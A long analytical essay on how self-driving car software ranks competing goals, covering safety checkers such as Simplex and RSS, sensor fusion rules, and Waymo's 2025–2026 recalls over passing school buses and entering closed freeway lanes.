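A planner that always picks the option with the best score can also keep changing its choice. Under the cost formula from Karlsruhe, if the car's lane is moving at 30 km/h and the next lane at 35, the penalty of 5 for changing lanes makes the two options score equally. If each speed estimate varies by 1 km/h from one reading to the next, a car that replans ten times a second may start moving left, return and start left again within a second. The drivers around it cannot tell which lane it will end up in. A faster computer makes this worse, because replanning twenty times a second gives the car twice as many chances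 to reverse its choice.

The usual remedy is hysteresis: a new option must beat the current one by a clear margin before the car switches. Orzechowski and colleagues built it into their cost arbitrator for this reason. With a margin of 3 km/h, the variation in the example no longer changes the decision. However, the margin also delays necessary switches. If the car's lane really is slowing down by 1 km/h every second, the car stays in it for about three seconds, or roughly 25 metres, longer than it would without the margin.

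Staying in a slow lane for three extra seconds hardly matters, but braking three seconds late for a pedestrian could kill her. It therefore makes sense to require little or no margin for starting an emergency stop and a larger one for ending it. A commitment condition similarly makes the car finish or properly abort a lane change once it has started.

### A simple program that watches a complicated one

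The verifier in Karlsruhe is a safety checker, an idea older than the current generation of automated cars. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In normal operation, a complicated, high-performance controller drives. A monitor checks whether its next command could lead to a dangerous state and, if so, hands control to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can prove. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a step in which the monitor returns control to the first controller once the system is safe and stable. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older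 747's.

The argument for such a checker is strong because testing alone cannot show that a complicated planner is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human driving in the United States causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles an hour, testing that target would take around 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again if the planning software changed. Engineers can prove properties of a small, fixed checker without driving those miles.

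The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. The simple controller has no room to recover if the monitor switches too late, but switching too early makes the car brake unnecessarily.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, can supply such a rule for road traffic. It turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

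$$d_{min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a_{accel}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{accel})^2}{2 a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{max,brake}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front car and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes at $a_{max,brake}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{accel}$ for the whole response time and then brakes only at $a_{min,brake}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

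Suppose both cars are doing 18 metres a second, or 40 mph, and the rear car takes half a second to respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the other values, so take 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, 4 for the rear car's braking and 8 for the front car's, purely as an illustration. Then

$$d_{min} = 9 + 0.25 + 45.1 - 20.3 \approx 34 \text{ metres}$$

Cutting the response time from one second to half a second reduces the required following distance from 49 metres to 34, with the same guarantee. The braking assumption matters even more. If the rear car could count on braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, it would need only 15 metres.

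Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance falls below the minimum. The car may continue for up to its response time, within the acceleration limit, and must then brake at $a_{min,brake}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule will never run into the one in front, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than the assumed limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the same-direction rule. But the proof doesn't apply if the front car stops dead because it has hit something. Covering that case would require a gap of 54 metres in the example. It would also mean treating every vehicle ahead as stationary, which the paper rejects because traffic could not flow.

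With several vehicles around, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because no rule requires the car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a car also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind. That duty would clash with the duty to brake for the car in front, so they left it out. This removes the feature interaction, but it also means that the following-distance rule does not help a car that is about to be hit from behind.

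RSS checks the driving decision, but Mobileye also needs a way to combine subsystems that disagree about the road. With three sensors and a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, the majority can decide. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that braking whenever any one of the three calls for it would triple the rate of unnecessary braking. But Mobileye points out that three systems can give three different answers about where the lane runs, leaving no majority.

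Its solution is the primary, guardian and fallback scheme. The primary and the fallback each produce a complete answer, such as a lane position or a trajectory. The guardian only checks whether the primary's answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer without a further check. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar proposal by Kopetz, in which a separate fourth subsystem makes the decision.

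Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each subsystem fails with probability $\epsilon$ and the failures are independent, the whole scheme has an error of order $\epsilon^2$. The reason is that at least two of the three have to fail together:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

If each one fails once in a thousand cases, the scheme fails about three times in a million. This assumes that the failures are independent, which is a demanding assumption. Suppose the guardian fails in one of every hundred cases where the primary fails, perhaps because heavy rain affects both. Those two alone would then fail together ten times in a million, more than three times the rate calculated for the whole scheme.

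### Can the checker cause the crash?

A safety checker can do harm if its response is wrong for where the car is. In the design from Karlsruhe, the last resort is an emergency stop, which skips verification. Spieker and colleagues say it should be simple and work without any knowledge of the context. The car would therefore stop in the same way on a level crossing, in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. This simplicity makes sense because the car must always have some command to carry out, and a complicated last resort could itself fail. But a car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train. Moving after a stop can also be wrong. In 2023, after a crash, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

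Defenders of checkers reply that a sudden stop should be rare. Spieker and colleagues let the car continue its last planned manoeuvre, if that is still safe, or follow the fail-safe trajectory before it resorts to a sudden stop. Mobileye's fallback is a second driving system that can keep the car moving. Steiner, in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars*, states the general requirement that a self-driving car be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. TrustMotion adds that a car can quickly reach a safe place, such as an emergency lane, because it is on the ground.

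Mobileye responds to the objection about excessive caution by accepting that a "safer" driving policy is not always a better one. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest car would crawl along more slowly than any human driver would, in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, and it would block everyone behind it. RSS therefore plans for the worst case only within stated assumptions, which regulators can tighten or relax. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, want companies to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, and want the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do.

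This is a good answer to the complaint about caution, because anyone can inspect the assumptions and argue about them. It is less convincing about stopping, because many city streets have no emergency lane, and a fallback that keeps driving needs working sensors and computers, which the car may have lost.

Acting earlier can reduce the harm. In the example with the lorry and the van, if the car had braked at 4 metres per second squared instead of 7, the van's driver, with the same reaction time, would have stayed more than nine metres behind. But the car would have needed 50 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking 18 metres sooner. Fast and reliable perception makes gentle intervention possible, while a checker that detects the danger late can only brake hard.

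### Putting rules around a learned planner

Checkers have become more important as developers hand planning over to neural networks. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system with separate learned models for sensing, planning and acting. The system also includes RSS, a set of safety principles that the models do not have to learn. Mobileye also trains a network to output control commands directly from sensor data, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe it as a redundant component for which a higher failure rate is acceptable.

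Mobileye argues that a network trained to predict what a human driver would do next will favour common but incorrect behaviour over rare but correct behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network that imitates them would do the same. Mobileye sells a competing approach, and developers of end-to-end systems can respond that reinforcement learning corrects such habits. Still, a network could learn the wrong priority order this way.

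RSS might not catch this mistake. Its basic rules concern collisions, right of way and places with limited visibility. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction with clear views may break none of them. The checker would need a separate rule for stop signs, and somebody would have to decide when other priorities override it.

Academic designs are more cautious about what the learned part may do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* treats the learned component as the untrustworthy controller and lets a monitor replace it. Spieker and colleagues similarly argue that their verifier would let developers try out immature learned manoeuvres without trusting them. They acknowledge that safety then depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions.

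A checker that relies on the planner's list of objects cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that list. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the method to perception, where learned and safety-oriented software can cooperate. An earlier variant, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks, but only for low-level control. *Synergistic Simplex* also warns that duplicating a learned component gives limited protection, because the copies can share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead. Waymo's validation layer is AI-based, so this advice applies to it too. If it was trained on much the same data as the planner, both could misjudge the same unusual scene, and the validation layer would approve the mistake.

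## How did robotaxis come to pass stopped school buses and enter closed lanes?

Waymo says its software checks every trajectory against traffic laws before the car follows it. Yet in the autumn of 2025, its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, at least once while children were getting off. When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, the driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the sign folds back.

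Waymo explained this failure, and several later ones, in recall filings to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it can carry out these recalls by changing the software or restricting where the cars drive, without sending them back to a garage. The filings call for some caution because they are Waymo's account of its own faults. But Waymo has the cars' logs, and in two of the filings it admits that the software gave priority to the wrong thing.

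### A courtesy rule and a stop arm

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a robotaxi with no safety operator on board came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation the following month, the robotaxi first stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove the full length of its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off as it went by the crossing control arm, a bar that makes children walk well clear of the front of the bus. It also passed the extended stop arm.

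Waymo explained why its cars passed stopped school buses in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted to NHTSA in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. Its software had features to keep the cars from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Sometimes, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

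The first event that Waymo traced to this fault also happened on 22 September. Waymo reported that the car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, but according to the federal notice the Atlanta car stopped, so it is unclear whether the two documents describe the same encounter.

Giving way to buses is a sensible rule, because a car that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board. Most drivers would pull forward a few metres to let the bus out. The rule does harm only when it takes priority over the duty to stay stopped for a school bus, as it did in Waymo's software.

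The ranking had apparently existed for some time, since Waymo told NHTSA that the courtesy features were present before the trouble began. The cars started passing stopped school buses only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then sometimes concluded during these encounters that the car was impeding a priority vehicle. The table shows why the ranking could have gone unnoticed until then.

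| Priority order | Software concludes the car is not in the way | Software concludes the car is in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way ranks above staying stopped | Car stays stopped | Car drives on |
| Staying stopped ranks above clearing the way | Car stays stopped | Car stays stopped |

Both priority orders produced the same behaviour unless the software classified the car as blocking a stopped school bus. Waymo could have driven any number of miles without such a case and not learned which order its software used. The August release moved some encounters into the right-hand column, where the order made a difference. The engineers who worked on prediction may have had no reason to look at the courtesy rule, and a test of the new release would have exposed the problem only if it included a case where the software classified the car as blocking a stopped school bus.

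The priority order was wrong whether or not the car's prediction was correct. A bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so the car was probably often wrong to conclude that it was impeding the bus, and going back to the old predictor would presumably have ended the incidents. But even if an ambulance really were waiting behind the car, the car should not drive through a group of children to make room for it. Waymo's remedy supports this diagnosis. The company changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over remaining stationary for the bus, and its description of the remedy does not mention the predictor.

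These cars had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop, so faster sensing would not have helped. A faster computer would only have made them start moving again sooner.

Waymo argues in the filing that the sensors and collision-avoidance software kept working while the cars drove past, and that no collision occurred. This matters somewhat, because a robotaxi that wrongly passes a bus is still scanning for children, while a human driver who does the same may not be. But the stop arm exists because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a lidar can see. The test by Liu and colleagues showed that even a quick computer can respond too late to a hazard that emerges from cover close ahead, whereas a car that stays stopped does not rely on reacting in time.

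The police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no school bus, and not every violation led to a citation, so the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus must have been far higher. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison is partly fair, but human drivers make that mistake separately, whereas Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect.

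### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. It had updated every affected car by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

A year later NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents based on press reports, lists the query in its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query...* as RQ26006, opened on 6 November 2026 and covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car was supposed to have the fix.

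The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix made no difference, because the period after it was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about fifty between the rollout and the query. Even if the number of incidents per week had fallen by three-quarters, more than half of them would have come after the fix, allowing for school holidays. But Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses, which is illegal however rarely it happens.

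The later incidents may also have other causes. A car might recognise the flashing lights too late to stop, or not at all, and changing the courtesy rule would help with neither. Remote assistance was also involved in one incident after the fix, in Austin on 12 January 2026. To tell whether the ranking itself is still wrong, investigators would need to know what each car had detected and which rule made it move. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) repeats Waymo's general reply to its critics, that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and sharply reduces crashes that cause injury. Waymo could have a good average record even if the fix failed, so that record does not answer NHTSA's question.

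### The car that slowed for a flood

Another recall concerns a car that detected a hazard and drove on, but the reason is less clear here. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that the car might not be able to get through, and the car slowed but kept going. Waymo said the general defect was that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

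Waymo names no priority error in the filing, so it is only an inference that this defect, like the school-bus fault, came from ranking progress above safety. The inference has some support because the defect appears only on faster roads. A car that stops in a live lane there may get hit from behind, and Waymo's engineers could have ranked that danger above water of uncertain depth. But the software may have underestimated the depth. Or slowing down may have been the only programmed response to water on such roads, in which case no ranking was involved.

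Waymo's initial remedy does not help to decide between these explanations, because it was meant to keep cars away from floodwater and did not change how they respond to it. On the day of the event, Waymo began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company that it still had to describe the final remedy.

### Between the cones

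The next recall involved both a priority error and a recognition failure. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off an adjacent lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo blames the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or" not recognising the construction zone. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether the software's priorities were wrong. They were if it recognised the closure and entered to avoid another hazard, but they may have been right if it never recognised the closure.

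Waymo does not divide the 13 events between the two causes in its filing. According to the chronology, the cars in the six Phoenix events "did not recognize" the ramp signs, which suggests a perception failure. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo repeats the "and/or", so the wrong ranking may account for all of them, for a few, or for some in combination with poor recognition. The evidence therefore does not support counting all 13 as priority errors.

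Waymo also does not identify the "other freeway hazards". Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. That would fit a car trying to get away from merging traffic, though it is one passenger's impression. A planner might well favor a closed lane in that situation because the cones keep other traffic out.

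There is a further reason why Waymo might have found it hard to separate the two causes. Suppose that a planner adds up penalties, as in the weighted sums described earlier, and that a lorry is merging into the car's lane. Staying there carries a penalty $H$ for the risk of a collision. Moving over between the cones carries a penalty $W$ if the lane beyond them is closed, and the software puts the probability of that at $p$. The car moves over if

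$$p\,W < H$$

With invented values of 100 for $W$, 30 for $H$ and 0.2 for $p$, the left side is 20, which is less than 30, so the car drives through the cones. Better recognition would have kept it out, since $p = 0.9$ gives 90. A penalty of 200 would also have kept it out, since that gives 40 without any change in recognition. An engineer could therefore reasonably call the event a recognition failure or a ranking failure. Only one label fits at the extremes. If $p$ is zero, no penalty will keep the car out, so the failure is one of recognition. If $W$ is smaller than $H$, the car will enter even when it is certain the lane is closed, so the failure is one of ranking.

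An enormous penalty for entering a closed lane would help protect anyone who may be working there on foot, but it could also keep the car from avoiding a collision. A few stray cones on the shoulder might lead the software to put the probability of a closure at 0.05. With a penalty of 1,000, the left side is now 50, and the car stays beside the merging lorry instead of escaping into a lane that is almost certainly open. Ranking collisions with other traffic very high is a reasonable starting point on a freeway, but Waymo concedes, by using the word "inappropriately", that its software carried this too far.

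In the first version of its filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised new operating procedures and software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were inside one. In the 2 July version, it added that the software now gave construction zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. Waymo therefore likely did find a ranking to correct, but because it made other changes too, someone outside the company can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new ranking.

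Waymo also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is perhaps the most robust part of the remedy, because it works even when the detection is uncertain. Braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph but less than 18 from 35 mph, so a car that has entered the zone by mistake has a much better chance of stopping for a worker if it is moving slowly. Other changes improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and allowed remote assistance to do more if a car entered such a zone.

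Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Waymo had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and it reopened freeway rides to the public on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

### Back in the closed lanes

The fix worked for about nine weeks of public service. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo recorded eight more events in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and on 9 November it recorded another three. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes these figures from the documents for a new recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 events.

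The three events on 9 November are probably the ones that prompted California to act. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, found that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the following week, which better fits the dates in the recall documents.

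The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said this had happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

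Potter reports that Waymo called these "largely isolated incidents", said nobody was hurt on Route 101, and said it was working with officials to return to the freeways. The first claim is hard to reconcile with 11 events in under six weeks, after a recall for much the same behaviour. But the cars presumably passed a great many closed lanes without entering them, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the June remedy had made entries rarer.

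Waymo has also not named a cause for the new defect. It told the press that in unusual circumstances a car "may enter and continue driving in" a closed lane, so it would be premature to conclude that the ranking was still at fault. The word "continue" is worrying, though, because the June software was supposed to recognise a construction zone from the inside and slow down. This may be partly because some of the cars in the new events were never part of the June recall, which covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recall also covers the sixth generation.

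As of late November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. That requirement sensibly covers both recognition and priorities, so cars that recognised cones but still drove between them would not meet it.

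### When the police are the rule

The DMV also based its decision on an incident that involved no cones. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with a crash.

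*Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video in which a Waymo car tries to pass two patrol cars in the fast lane. When an officer swerves in front of it, the Waymo quickly tries to steer around him. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

The car reacted quickly. If its software classified the patrol car as an erratic driver, getting past promptly was a reasonable response, and a car that reacted faster might have got past and driven at speed onto a stretch of freeway that the police believed was empty. Hogan was baffled by the first traffic break he met, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police car was weaving with its lights on. An ADS needs a similar default for situations it can't interpret. The video can't show whether the Waymo car failed to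 recognise the police or recognised them and gave making progress a higher priority.

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which the car had recognised the officer directing traffic. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

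These accounts suggest that the car stopped, then moved off when it could no longer see the person who had told it to stop. If so, the software may have correctly ranked the officer above the traffic light but dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. The effect on the road is the same as if it had ranked the officer last. Uber's software in Tempe made a related mistake when it discarded a pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

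The obvious fix is to store the officer's instruction, but the software then needs a rule for how long to keep it. A passing van may hide the officer for three seconds, or the officer may walk away while the van blocks the view. A car that drops the instruction too soon drives into the junction against a raised hand, while keeping it too long holds up traffic at a green light. The first mistake is much more dangerous, so the software should lean towards keeping the instruction longer, and a car that still can't determine whether it applies after a while can ask remote assistance. Faster cameras would detect sooner that the officer was out of sight, but they wouldn't help the software decide whether the instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

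## What does the car do when its sensors disagree?

When Waymo's car lost sight of the police officer, it had too little evidence. A car can also have contradictory evidence. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a mirror reflection that a camera can record as a real object while lidar measures empty space. The planner usually receives only the fused estimate, so if sensor fusion resolves the conflict wrongly, the planner will apply even a perfect priority order to an incorrect picture of the scene.

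### Matching, weighting and naming

Fusion starts by working out which readings belong to the same object. The software predicts where each tracked object should be and looks for new detections near that position. If it expects a cyclist 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, a camera detection at 31 metres and 2.2 metres to the right is probably that cyclist, but a lidar detection 6 metres to the right is probably someone else. Engineers call the permitted distance from the predicted position a gate, and make it wider for less precise sensors. The software counts one cyclist as two if the gate is too narrow, and two people as one if it is too wide.

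The software then combines the matched readings, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The standard method weights each reading $x$ by the inverse of its variance $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the sensor's typical error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose a camera measures a pedestrian at 42 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and radar measures her at 40 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The camera's weight is 0.25 and the radar's is 4, so the radar counts sixteen times as much. The fused distance is 40.1 metres, with an error of 0.49 metres, slightly better than the radar alone.

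Suppose the camera has found a pedestrian at 20 metres, the radar has picked up a parked lorry at 60 metres, and the software has wrongly matched the two. If each sensor has a typical error of 1 metre, the fused distance is 40 metres, where there is nothing. A car doing 40 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, so it appears to have plenty of room when it is already too close to the pedestrian. Worse, the formula gives this fictitious object an error of only 0.7 metres. The readings do not appear in the formula for $\hat{\sigma}$, so the result looks equally precise whether they agree or are 40 metres apart.

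A simple check catches this. Divide the gap between the readings by the gap that their errors would normally produce:

$$\frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

The compatible pair scores about 1 and the incompatible pair about 28. A score much above 3 suggests that the sensors are measuring different things or that one of them is wrong, so the software should not average their readings.

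*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the check doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong. It suggests predicting the current scene from the last few moments and the car's own movement, then distrusting the sensor that departs further from the prediction. That should work well when a camera develops a fault. I am less sure it would help in an emergency, because a sensor that correctly detects a child running out from behind a van would also depart from the prediction.

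The software must also classify the object. One detector may score it as 70% likely to be a pedestrian while another scores it as 60% likely to be a bicycle. The software can combine the scores or give one detector priority. It then uses the label to help predict where the object will go next.

### Either sensor, or both?

When one sensor reports a hazard and the other reports nothing, averaging doesn't help. Engineers can let either sensor trigger the brakes, or require both to report a hazard. As an invented example, suppose each sensor misses 10% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes.

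| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlated errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either may trigger | 1% | 4% | 1.99% | 1.7% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 16% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Suppose each sensor misses 10% of hazards and their errors are independent. If the car responds when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses only the 1% of hazards that both sensors miss (0.1 × 0.1), but it has nearly twice as many false alarms as it would with one sensor. If it responds only when both sensors report a hazard, it has almost no false alarms but misses nearly twice as many hazards.

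In the correlated columns, lidar is assumed to miss 40% of the hazards the camera misses and to repeat 30% of the camera's false alarms. The "either" rule then misses four times as many hazards as it would if the sensors failed independently, and the "both" rule raises thirty times as many false alarms. Both rules still help, but correlation reduces their benefits by roughly 30%. It reduces their drawbacks by about the same proportion, because sensors that fail together disagree less often.

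Real sensors tend to fail together. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, 2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of the 187,544 objects each one found. The miss rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | At least one misses |
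|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 62.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 71.6% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 29.1% |

The fifth column shows the objects that the "either" rule misses, and the last column shows those that the "both" rule misses. These figures don't measure how often a robotaxi would overlook someone, because the detectors are research software and the objects include distant and partly hidden ones. But even within 10 metres, the two detectors failed together nearly twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Cao and colleagues counted missed objects but not false alarms, so their data cover only one side of the trade-off between the two rules.

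Elon Musk, whose company Tesla relies on cameras, sees disagreement between sensors as a reason to use fewer kinds of sensor. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked, arguing that the ambiguity increases risk (Electrek, 2025). He has a point, since adding a second sensor makes either false alarms or misses more common under either simple rule. But removing the lidar does not correct a camera that has missed a pedestrian, and it takes away the reading that would have exposed the mistake. Waymo argues that radar can detect things through heavy rain, fog or dust that hide them from a camera.

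Musk also said that such conflicts were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo announced freeway rides that November, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that Musk replied, "Congrats." California's freeway ban a year later doesn't show that Musk was right, because Waymo has not said what caused the latest closed-lane events.

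Data from Cao and colleagues suggest that no fixed rule can settle which sensor the car should trust. The camera was the only sensor to detect 13.7% of pedestrians, and lidar was the only one to detect 20.8%, so a car that always favoured one sensor would ignore many people the other had detected. The camera-only share was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, even though designers often favour lidar at short range.

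### Certain, and wrong

Some fusion methods try to represent doubt explicitly. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a source can divide its belief among single possibilities, groups such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and "don't know". Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and scaling up whatever remains:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

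Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sources' beliefs, and $K$ is the total belief in contradictory combinations.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who examined the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), devised a well-known counterexample. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the calculation. The contradictory combinations add up to $K = 0.9999$, and the doctors agree only on a tumour, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing that by the remaining $1 - K = 0.0001$ gives 1, so under the rule the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

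A camera might assign 99% to "pedestrian" and 1% to "plastic bag", while radar assigns 99% to "vehicle" and 1% to "plastic bag". Combining the two with Dempster's rule would assign 100% to "plastic bag", and based on that result the car could reasonably drive over the object.

The rule's answer would be right if both sensors were infallible, because each would have ruled out the other's most likely object. But sensors make mistakes, and *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes how to account for this by discounting each source according to its reliability before combining them. If the software moves just 10% of each sensor's belief to "don't know", the plastic bag falls from certainty to 1%, while "pedestrian" and "vehicle" get 47% each, so the planner can detect that the sensors disagree.

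Another remedy is Yager's rule, which assigns all the contradictory belief to "don't know". *DSmT* applies it to a version of Zadeh's example. In the street example, the rule leaves 99.99% of the belief undecided, which reflects the sensors' disagreement, but the car still has to act. Software could also avoid Dempster's rule when the conflict is high, though *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory establishes in advance when to trust the result.

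### Learning whom to trust

In many current systems, a neural network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor. Cao and colleagues object that engineers cannot inspect those weights before the car is on the road. They instead built a map that divides the area around the car into cells. Each cell has a reliability score for the camera and another for the lidar, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points.

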